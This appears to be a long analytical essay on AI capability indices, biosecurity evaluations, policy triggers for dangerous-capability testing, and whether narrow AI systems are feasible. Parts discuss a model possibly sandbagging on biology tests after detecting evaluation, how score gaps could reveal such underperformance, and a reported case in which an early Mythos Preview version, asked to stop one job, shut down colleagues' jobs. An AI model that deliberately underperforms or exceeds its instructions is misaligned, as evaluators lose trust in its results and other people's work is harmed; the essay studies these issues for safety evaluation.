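GPT-6.2 Astra's small gain on VCT over GPT-6 Astra fits the earlier trend, so it needn't mean that biology has fallen behind. The two models came out two and a half months apart, and at the recent pace the frontier gains about three ECI points in that time. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the VCT score rose from 52% to about 58%. If GPT-5.5's general ECI was close to the 160 of GPT-5.5 Pro, general capability rose by about six points over the same period. That implies a slope of 0.04 on the ECI's curve, half as steep as WeirdML's. Three more points should then bring the VCT score to about 61%, which is what SecureBio measured for GPT-6.2 Astra.

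The match is closer than the data can support, since the slope comes from two models and rounded scores, but a gain of three percentage points on VCT is about what ordinary general progress would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, which is harder to pass using shortcuts, so tricks specific to the old questions probably don't explain its result. The drops in score on MBCT and WCB are harder to reconcile with a single rising ability. They could reflect real differences between skills or just variation between versions of a model.

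OpenAI's easier biology tests showed a slight decline and its harder ones a small net gain, while Sequitur Research reported large improvements. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of Sequitur's tests, which simulates several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. The model has to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. If Sequitur's large gains came from tests like this, they would resemble the results in cyber, where long simulated attacks revealed differences between models that short exercises did not.

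In a more open-ended test, two experts in pandemic science gave the railfree model minimal prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, to see whether it could come up with new biological threats. They judged it weak at this and found that it struggled to combine known concepts creatively. Strong scores on questions with known answers evidently don't guarantee this kind of originality.

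OpenAI is also experimenting with a test called Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. The model can't have read the results in a paper, so the test separates prediction from recall better than most. But Bio-Probe has only 21 experimental results, so a right-or-wrong score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra detected that it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. OpenAI did find more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra. But the results on SecureBio's written tests are not what we would expect if the model were withholding dangerous help. Its score rose on HPCT, which covers the most worrying pathogens, and fell on MBCT, which covers everyday laboratory methods.

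### Why "Critical" in cyber and "High" in biology can't be compared

OpenAI's ratings of GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" in cyber and "High" in biology, don't show that the model is more advanced in cyber. OpenAI defines each level by what a model could bring about in that field, and these outcomes have no common unit. "Critical" in cyber concerns attacking well-protected systems without human help, while "High" in biology means that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

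Suppose a typical model reaches "Critical" in cyber at an ECI of 165 and in biology at 175 (both numbers are invented). A model at 168 that is exactly as good at both subjects as its general capability predicts (a residual of zero in each) would be rated "Critical" in cyber and "High" in biology.

The history of the ratings is consistent with cyber and biology having thresholds at different levels. In cyber, the rating rose to "Critical" with a gain of only four ECI points over GPT-5.6 Sol, which has an ECI of 162 according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In biology, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in August 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra is still rated "High", although the best general ECI has risen by at least 16 points since then, from 150 to 166 or more.

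The ratings also rest on different standards of evidence. OpenAI ran further tests before it confirmed Astra's cyber rating, but it rated ChatGPT agent "High" in biology in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. OpenAI says it has begun preparing for a model that reaches "Critical" in biology too.

### From test scores to the laboratory bench

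Written tests don't directly measure whether a model can help a novice. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization, separates tests of a model's capability from tests of its safeguards and from uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with AI. It notes that a higher knowledge score may add little risk if someone still lacks materials, practical skill or a laboratory. Help with a failed experiment could add more risk if it gets the person past a step they couldn't have managed alone.

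*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* reports that SecureBio's team has checked AI-written protocols experimentally and found that the capability carried over to the lab. But a beginner with a sound protocol can still contaminate a sample or misjudge what a healthy culture looks like.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

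With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to at least about 22%. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on completion but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Completing the whole sequence is also a demanding measure, because partial progress doesn't count. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no effect. If the effect were real and applied to every step, the chance of completing a project with four independent steps would rise by a factor of 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, but it had too few successes to rule it out.

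The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory experience. Three biologists spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for SecureBio. The models often discussed concepts but withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this would limit the help to novices, but that the answers might still be useful to experienced researchers choosing a direction. In one case, a model proposed experiments that largely matched a study the researchers had done but not published. It also misread a paper, and defended the mistake until someone pointed it out.

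The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Today's best models are at least 16 ECI points ahead of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. A forecaster can use VCT scores from several generations of models to estimate how much difference 16 points should make on that test. But there is only one trial of success at the bench, which isn't enough to estimate how steeply success rises with general capability.

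## Using a general score to decide when to test for danger

The laboratory trial needed 153 volunteers, and no developer could repeat it for every model it trains. Developers can instead run ordinary benchmarks on every model and reserve the expensive tests of dangerous capabilities for models whose general score exceeds a chosen threshold. This screen can measure danger imprecisely as long as it catches nearly all the dangerous models and rules out enough harmless ones to save effort.

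### Triggers in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, screens general-purpose models by training compute. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate and reduce the risks. The Commission says this requirement affects only a small number of companies.

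Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to benchmark. But Pimpale and colleagues found in their backtest that compute predicts results less well than a general score does. A fixed compute threshold also catches fewer capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a model that would have needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024, just meeting the threshold, needs about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, a ninth of the threshold.

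Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out two levels of assessment. Companies that sign run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. A trigger can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access to the model. Worrying results lead to broader tests or a full risk assessment. Since every model needs a full assessment before it goes on the market, the lighter evaluations mainly affect how early thorough testing begins.

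The code also lets developers do less for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, such a model doesn't need independent outside evaluators, and similarity is judged partly by benchmark performance. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers needn't publish summaries of their safety framework and model report. Using benchmark scores to exempt a model from safety checks requires stronger evidence than using them to select models for testing. Equal scores are good evidence about a cheaper version of the same model, but much weaker evidence about a model trained on different data.

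### Triggers in company policy

Anthropic used to have numerical triggers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive it. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model showed at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute" on automated tests in risk-relevant domains.
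- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

Effective compute counts better methods as well as more hardware. A fourfold increase means the new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times the training compute. If a model met neither condition, Anthropic required no further testing, though the official in charge of the policy could still order it.

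We estimate that the six-month trigger would usually have come before the trigger for a fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of a year's ordinary progress in which compute and efficiency each triple, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has neither number. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analyzed. Judgment can account for things a formula would miss, but outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has applied it consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had already found this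 problem across the industry, where vague commitments often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. It scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, and Anthropic's ranked highest with only 34%.

Google DeepMind screens models by testing directly for dangerous skills. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind can test more often or move the alert threshold. In a later update, Google DeepMind (2025) still described these evaluations as the core of its risk assessment.

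A trigger based on a general score could include a buffer too. Suppose that models typically become dangerous at an ECI of 170 (an invented number), that a developer tests every six months, and that the frontier gains 14 points a year. Seven points of buffer would cover progress between tests, and another five would allow for a model that is unusually good at the dangerous skill. The trigger would then be 158.

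### How Anthropic used its own index on Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before giving its staff wide access to an early version.

The general signal rightly prompted a review, which the model passed, but early versions later did real damage. When a researcher asked one to stop a single evaluation job, it shut down everyone else's similar jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it gave staff access. The problems arose in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests did not imitate well.

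The second part was a formal measurement using the Anthropic ECI, the company's version of Epoch AI's index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up AI research, because its policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a dangerous threshold if automation plausibly caused it. Analysts fitted one straight line to the scores of Anthropic's best models up to a chosen model and another to the scores from that model onwards, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. They repeated this with three different dividing points. The slopes below come from the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

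| Dividing point | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

All three ratios suggest that progress sped up, but the largest depends heavily on one step of about 11 points between two models released two months apart. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 2.1. The score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely and a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have changed it.

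Ratios near or above two could have meant that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but Anthropic needed other evidence to decide. It decided that it hadn't, mainly because staff who used the model every day found that it was not close to replacing senior researchers. In interviews, the people behind the advances Anthropic could identify also said that they had made those advances without significant help from AI, though outsiders can't check this because the details are secret. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, since research also depends on computing power. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

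The 11-point step took two months, though progress on the scale had averaged about 15 points a year. A step that size would use up almost all of the 12-point safety buffer in the earlier example.

### What a trigger catches and what it misses

A short calculation shows how far below the danger threshold the trigger for testing should be. Scores are in standard deviations above the average model. Suppose general capability and a dangerous skill are each normally distributed and correlate at 0.9, and a model becomes dangerous at 1.5 on the skill. A new model scores 1.2 on general capability. As in the earlier forecasting example, a correlation of 0.9 leaves an unexplained spread of 0.44 in the skill.

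expected skill = 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08

distance to the threshold = (1.5 − 1.08) / 0.44 = 0.96 standard deviations

A normally distributed quantity is more than 0.96 standard deviations above its mean about 17% of the time. So the model has about a one in six chance of already being dangerous, even though its general score is well below 1.5.

The same assumptions show what happens when a developer moves the trigger. Out of 1,000 models, about 67 would be over the danger threshold.

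| Trigger on the general scale | Models tested | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Needless tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67 | 44 | 23 | 23 |
| 1.2 | 115 | 56 | 11 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 184 | 63 | 4 | 121 |
| 0.6 | 274 | 66 | 1 | 208 |

A trigger of 1.5, the same number as the danger threshold, misses a third of the dangerous models. Lowering the trigger to 1.2 finds 12 more but requires 48 extra tests, or four for each additional dangerous model found. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 finds only three more and requires 90 extra tests, or 30 for each.

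The best score at which to start testing depends on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model. If a miss is 50 times as bad as having to run a test, a developer should test any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. In this example, that means every model with a general score above about 0.7.

A weaker correlation matters most for models with lower scores. If the correlation were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the model at 1.2 would have an 18% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as before. But an average model's chance would rise from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 56. A developer who wants to skip tests for weak models therefore needs good evidence that the correlation is high. Ren and colleagues found a correlation that high for hazardous knowledge, but nobody has established a comparable figure for practical help with a weapon.

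The number of tests saved also depends on which models a developer makes. A leading company's new flagship will nearly always score above the trigger, so the screen would rarely save a test there. Most of the savings would come from smaller models and minor updates.

### Models with unusual training

The 17% applies to a model developed in roughly the same way as the others in the sample. Suppose a developer gives a model extra training that adds one standard deviation to its dangerous skill and nothing to its general capability. At a general score of 0.6, this model has a 54% chance of being over the threshold, compared with about 1% for an ordinary model. A trigger of 0.9 would leave both models untested.

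A low general score can't rule out danger from a model trained for a dangerous skill, or from a specialised system such as one that designs proteins. A general model can also have a large lead in one skill. For example, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber. A sensible rule would take into account both the model's training and its score, and would require direct tests if the training covered anything close to a dangerous skill.

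### Scores that look too low

A general score is also useful after a direct test, because it gives evaluators an expected result. A large departure from that result, in either direction, is a reason to recheck the test. In Anthropic's biology tests, for example, Mythos Preview did worse than the less capable Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at evading the checks on DNA orders. That could be a real weakness, but evaluators should check whether refusals, faulty tools or poor prompts caused it.

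Evaluators should also consider whether the model is hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model scores 2.0 standard deviations above average in general capability but only 0.6 above average on the dangerous skill. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, we would expect it to score 1.8 on the dangerous skill. The gap of 1.2 is 2.75 times the standard deviation of scores around the prediction, and a model would fall that far below expectation by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

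Smaller deceptions would be much harder to detect. A model with a general score of 1.8 should score about 1.62 on the skill. If it held back and scored 1.4, it would appear to be below the danger threshold, and the gap of half a standard deviation would look ordinary. A model that held back on every test would lower its general score too, leaving no gap. A suspiciously low score is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a score close to the expected one is only weak evidence that the model didn't hold back.

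### Testing every model directly

The alternative is to ignore general scores and test every model for each dangerous skill. A direct test can catch a model trained specially for that skill, and evaluators don't have to assume that future models will follow the same correlation as past ones. Some direct tests are also cheap. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the UK government's hardest simulated network cost $429, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, so there is little reason to use a general score to decide whether to run cyber tests like this one.

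Biology is harder to test because the most informative tests need people. Expert questioning and trials with volunteers take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. Although Anthropic is committed to direct testing, it then relied on automated tests to judge how far those results applied to the released model, and concluded that the two had similar dangerous capabilities.

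Direct tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most objective evaluations, so the company relied more on trends and its staff's opinions. Evaluators also can only test for dangers they have thought of, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Evaluators can use a sudden rise in general capability as a signal to start looking for new dangers, although it won't show what those dangers are.

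## Whether narrow systems remain possible when capabilities rise together

Developers would need far fewer tests for danger if they could build a system that was excellent at designing drugs, say, but useless at hacking. The general capability factor doesn't show that such a system is impossible, even if models that do well in one domain nearly always do well in the others. A weaker claim, that narrow systems are possible but perform worse than general ones at hard tasks, is harder to dismiss.

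### From correlation to impossibility

If two skills are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9 across models, a model two standard deviations above average in one has only about a one in 55,000 chance of being below average in the other. Developers have released far fewer frontier models than that, so a model this lopsided looks close to impossible.

But this calculation applies only to models developed in the same way as those in the sample, nearly all of which were meant to be general. A survey of supermarkets would probably find a strong correlation between the choice of bread and the choice of vegetables, since large shops have more of everything, but it wouldn't show that bakeries can't exist.

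AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at go, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, are narrow systems. Neither appears in the tables of benchmark scores behind the general factor. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and AlphaFold can't read or answer exam questions. If an analyst entered zeros for it, AlphaFold would get a very low ECI despite being superb at predicting protein shapes.

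Leaving out specialist systems can greatly raise the correlation between skills. Suppose that 95% of systems are general ones whose two skills correlate at 0.9. The other 5% are specialists. Half of them are two standard deviations above average in the first skill and two below in the second, and the other half are the reverse. The correlation across all the systems is then only 0.57. The high correlations in the literature therefore partly reflect which systems researchers chose to count.

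### Why a specialist might still lose

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, start by observing that today's most competent systems in any one domain are general. The best coding models can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. To make a model for one field, developers usually train a general model further. AlphaFold is an exception, but the observation holds for coding, mathematics and most office work.

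One explanation is that hard tasks in a single domain draw on broad knowledge. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a translator as good as a person would need to understand sports, technical subjects, cultural references and human motives, even though the task is only to turn text in one language into text in another. Go doesn't require this breadth because the rules and the board contain everything that matters.

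Driving is a disputed case. Michaud and colleagues use it as an example of a task that developers can teach with driving data alone, without a library of text. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that the physicist Anthony Aguirre revised in 2025, also says that relatively small systems can drive fairly reliably, but it argues that driving reliably enough to be safe requires extensive knowledge of the real world. Both could be right, because a narrow system may handle ordinary traffic well but fail when a police officer directs cars by hand. Breadth could therefore matter mostly in rare cases.

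Whether a developer can build a narrow system that excels in a demanding domain depends on why scores rise together. If one ability drives all the scores, as the deep explanation holds, the developer can't build such a system without also making it good at most other domains. The contingent explanation is that scores rise together because developers work on many separate abilities, in which case a developer could choose to work on only one.

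Thomson's account of overlapping skills implies an answer between these two. If each domain draws on 700 of 1,000 small skills, as in the earlier example, a specialist that matches the best general model in chemistry will have about 70% of the skills that any other domain requires, so it won't be very weak elsewhere. If each domain used only 100 skills, the specialist would have about ten of the 100 needed for another domain. A correlation of 0.7 could come from a 70% overlap, which makes narrow systems hard to build, or from shared budgets, which don't make them any harder to build.

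### Skills that take broader training to learn

Michaud and colleagues tested one way breadth could be necessary. They built an artificial task in which a small neural network receives a string of 64 random bits (zeros and ones) and must compute whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Four extra "control" bits specify which positions count. Each of four simple skills uses four positions, and a composite skill uses all 16 of those positions.

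Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the simple skills and the composite one, 27 learned the composite skill. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite skill alone learned it, even after two billion examples. The networks trained on the mixture did better even though they saw the same total number of examples and only a fifth of those were composite.

A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant positions still does no better than chance on this task. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that learns the four simple skills can work out four odd-or-even answers and then combine them, which is much easier than finding all 16 positions at once. An extra layer helped with this. With only one hidden layer, 19 of the 40 networks learned the composite skill, and they learned it more slowly.

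The experiment shows that training on a single skill can fail where broader training succeeds, but it is weak evidence that a specialist needs broad knowledge of the world. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't claim that real tasks behave the same way. Unlike in this task, partial knowledge improves performance on most real skills. A student who half understands chemistry, for example, will beat chance on an exam. The broader training also covered only the composite skill and its four components, with no unrelated material such as Roman history for a coding model.

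### Cutting a small model out of a large one

Even if a skill takes broad training to learn, the finished system may not have to stay broad. A developer could train a general model and then keep only the abilities that one task needs. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In pruning, they removed parts of a large network and trained the remainder on the target task to recover lost performance. In distillation, they trained a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one.

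Pruning generally worked better. In one test, pruned networks needed fewer examples to recognize handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy than distilled networks or ones trained from scratch, and only pruning reliably reached that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. In another, pruning a version of Meta's Llama model with about a billion parameters took the least data to produce a small model that predicts Python code.

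But a smaller model isn't necessarily a narrower one. Michaud and colleagues didn't check what else the pruned Python model could still do. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python, so if the model had a separate set of "Python neurons", their method didn't find it. In their artificial task, two unrelated skills often depended on the same neurons, though an extra training step that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero did separate them.

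Michaud and colleagues connect these results to what makes a model general. If a model is general because it has learned many task-specific circuits, developers should in principle be able to transfer the relevant circuits to a competent narrow model. If it is general because it runs "a single unified algorithm", narrow systems as strong as general ones could be hard to build. This distinction is close to the dispute between the contingent and deep explanations, and it suggests a way to test them. A pruned model that kept its full strength in one domain and lost nearly all of it elsewhere would be good evidence for separate abilities. Nobody seems to have shown this in a frontier model yet.

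### Where specialists are ahead

*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that in parts of biology, purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models (models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) on specific tasks. In one comparison from November 2025, for example, general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialized ones at predicting how active a gene is, although further training might close the gap. Those models were general-purpose only within DNA, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a chatbot would do.

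Some breadth within a field does seem to help. RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool that the University of Washington released in December 2025, does work that previously took several specialized models, and is about ten times as fast as its predecessor. The result was more mixed in translation, where, according to Drexler, Google trained one system on 12 language pairs without making it larger than a system for a single pair. Its quality was "reasonably close" to that of the best single-pair systems, so Google gave up a little quality but didn't need a separate system for each pair.

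Language models that specialize in one field have a smaller advantage. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. Teran reports that it beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of biological research skills. OpenAI's specialized cyber model lost its lead over the company's general models within two weeks.

These cases suggest that narrow systems do best when the input is unlike ordinary text and success can be clearly scored, as with protein shapes and board games. General models, or specialists that developers build from them, do better at work that depends on instructions, context and common sense. The factor is therefore a poor guide to whether a specialist can outperform general models at protein design, but it gives some reason to doubt that a narrow system could do a lawyer's work.

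### Narrow skills, narrow roles and missing goals

People who want a safer alternative to general AI agents have proposed different things under similar names. Specialized tools such as AlphaFold have narrow skills, while Drexler's services have narrow roles but may have broad knowledge. A third proposal is a system with broad knowledge and reasoning but no goals.

A high general factor is a problem only for the proposal to build systems with narrow skills, and only if the factor comes from a shared ability or a large overlap between domains. Even then, the problem is limited to specialists in open-ended work, such as a legal adviser that understands contracts, people and business but can't write a persuasive scam. It doesn't extend to Go or protein folding, where specialist systems have already succeeded.

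Drexler argues that a system's task can be limited without limiting its knowledge. A translation system could contain knowledge of history, molecular biology and mathematics and still only translate text. In his model, AI becomes general through a large collection of such services, including services that develop new services, rather than through a single agent that does everything. Developers can also control what information each service receives, how long it keeps that information and what resources it can use.

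*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after his report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), objects that he neglected foundation models. It says the report left readers picturing developers training a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. That picture has turned out to be largely wrong, but the post allows that Drexler may not have intended it, and his argument about translation doesn't depend on it. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler restated the services model to account for large language models, and he still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

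Foundation models change what keeps a service narrow. If a company builds a translation service on a general model, the model may also be able to write exploits, and only the surrounding software stops a customer from using it that way. Someone who steals the model gets all its skills. Developers can still give a model a narrow role when its capabilities are correlated, but the correlation makes a failure in whatever enforces that role more harmful.

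*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system with broad knowledge and no goals. One part generates theories that could explain observations. Another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The training is meant to reward only accurate probabilities, so the system, unlike a chess program built to win, has no reason to favor one outcome in the world over another.

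Bengio and colleagues, building partly on Tegmark's framework, divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose most of the dangers of losing control. Their proposed Scientist AI has no goals by design and can act only by giving probabilities, but its intelligence can be as broad as developers can make it. Narrow agents such as self-driving systems have limited intelligence instead. Bengio and colleagues think these agents might be safe enough to operate, though several narrow systems could still collude.

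Aguirre uses a similar division to define "tool AI". He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability, and he wants developers to avoid that combination. His definition of tool AI includes AlphaGo, which was highly capable but narrow, and a broad, capable "oracle" that only answers questions. He still expects systems with two of the three properties to take major effort to manage. Michaud, Tegmark and their colleagues favour narrow tools. They suggest that an ecosystem of such tools could reduce the risk of losing control, because a system needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own in the world.

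The factor describes skills, not goals, so it doesn't rule out a broad system without goals. A strong factor would help such a system, because broad knowledge would improve its predictions in every field. But the system may be easy to turn into an agent. Aguirre acknowledges that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or capability tends to increase the other two. Ruan and colleagues' results on agent benchmarks support part of this, since ordinary test scores predicted how well models carried out long series of actions.

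Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer with ordinary software and report back what happened. The user would then be supplying the goal, and the software the ability to act, that Scientist AI lacks. As a defence, they propose a second Scientist AI that blocks questions or answers that are too likely to cause harm. They also say that technical measures aren't enough without laws and international agreements.

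### Would anyone choose the narrower system?

All these designs could be possible and still lose in the market. A company that can build one general agent has little reason to sell a dozen limited products, and customers have little reason to buy them if their rivals use general agents. Aguirre gives the example of a military commander whose opponent makes faster decisions with AI assistance. The commander may feel forced to hand over one decision after another to an AI system, until the commander only approves what it suggests.

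A general model can cost less than a set of specialists, even if the specialists are just as good. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and can serve 50 industries, while a specialist for one industry costs $50 million. One specialist is 20 times cheaper, but 50 of them cost $2.5 billion. The general model is the better investment for any company that expects to serve more than 20 industries.

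Drexler replies that customers pay for services, and no single service needs every skill. He expects AI to automate much of AI development, which should make new services cheaper. In the example above, if the cost of a specialist fell to $10 million, all 50 together would cost half as much as the general model. They would lose that advantage if automation cut the cost of general models by the same proportion.

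He also separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Missile defence and high-frequency trading happen too fast for people, so competition will push users to give AI direct control of them. Long-term strategy leaves time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person a list of excellent options. This is a good argument that leaders can compete without giving up control, but a weaker prediction that they will keep it, because a person who always picks the top option has given up control in practice.

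Some buyers will want an agent because it needs no supervision. An investor might value a system that earns money by any legal means far more than a set of bounded services, even if the services do more for the economy as a whole. Drexler recognizes that systems with such open-ended aims pose particularly difficult problems. He also expects someone to build a general agent unless others prevent it, and hopes that by then the world will have capable services to help manage it.

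Aguirre would change the incentives by law. He proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations on the total computing that goes into a model, and a cap of 10²⁰ operations per second on how fast it runs. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if no one proved negligence. They could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is narrow, weak or passive, or that they can control it reliably. Narrow tools could easily stay under the caps. AlphaFold, he notes, used only about 1/100,000 of GPT-4's training compute.

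These rules would need cooperation from at least the United States and China. The compute cap would also weaken over time, like the European Union's compute threshold. If general models became more efficient as quickly as image recognition did in a study Aguirre cites, a model that now needs ten times the permitted compute would fit under the cap in about two and a half years. Regulators could lower the cap, but they would have to keep agreeing to do so as breaking it became more commercially valuable.

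Another reply is to accept that companies will build general agents and use safer systems to watch them. Scientist AI could estimate the risk of harm from an agent's proposed action and block the action if that risk was too high. Bengio and colleagues say that such a guard must be at least as capable as the agent it watches, or the agent could find ways around it. A specialized tool would probably do this job worse than a broad system without goals.

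### Narrow tools that may be dangerous

Narrowness reduces some risks much more than others. A system that can only predict how proteins fold can't manage a bank account or persuade people to let it out of a laboratory, so it is very unlikely to take control from people. But it could still help a person who wants to misuse it. AlphaGo is harmless mainly because playing Go is harmless. An equally narrow system for finding ways to make a virus more dangerous would be a threat, which is why Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it was narrow and passive.

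Biological design tools are the most pressing case. They can help researchers develop medicines by proposing new proteins or predicting the effects of a genetic change, and some of the same abilities could help someone design a harmful biological agent. In *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI catalogued more than 360 biological models. Fewer than 3% had any safeguards, counting filtering of the training data, risk evaluations, refusals and limits on access.

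Many of the 97% without safeguards may have no plausible harmful use, so their developers would have had little reason to add protection. The most capable models, such as AlphaFold 3 and the protein model ESM3, also tended to have more safeguards. Even so, developers don't normally include safeguards when they release a biological model. Some capable tools are also open source. Anyone can run the University of Washington's RFdiffusion3, for example, without going through a company that could refuse a request.

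Since these tools have no ECI and probably use too little compute to trigger compute-based rules, regulators would have to screen them by what they do or what data went into them. The remaining barriers are largely physical, because someone has to make what the tool designs, and most people would have to order the DNA from a supplier. But Teran warns that comparing orders with known dangerous sequences may miss an AI-designed one that works the same way but has a different sequence.

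General models can also make narrow tools easier to misuse. Users of biological design software used to need to know how to install it, write code and interpret the output. Teran reports that coding agents can now do much of this from high-level instructions, though the safeguards on leading models often interfere, including with legitimate researchers' work. An unchanged design tool can therefore become more hazardous after its release as the general models that can operate it improve.

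## Removing a dangerous skill from a general model

Developers who want a safer system could also build a general model and remove one dangerous skill. Whether this works is evidence of how much a model's skills depend on a general capability factor. If a model can lose its knowledge of dangerous pathogens and keep its skill in law, mathematics and programming, these abilities can't all depend entirely on one shared ability.

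Developers can try to remove a dangerous skill from a general model in three ways. Filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data. Localisation confines the skill to part of the network, which developers then delete. Unlearning changes a model that has already learned the skill, in order to remove it.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but the unsafe knowledge stays in the model's weights, as O'Brien, who led a large study of filtering, points out. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to answer hazardous questions when a special marker comes before the answer, and to refuse otherwise. The company running the model controls the marker through its software, so ordinary users get refusals even though the model retains all the hazardous knowledge. This may be a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show whether skills can be separated.

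### Leaving dangerous material out

Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. To filter this text, developers label its documents and drop the dangerous ones, then train a model from scratch on the rest. Researchers also train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered text to measure what the filter removed.

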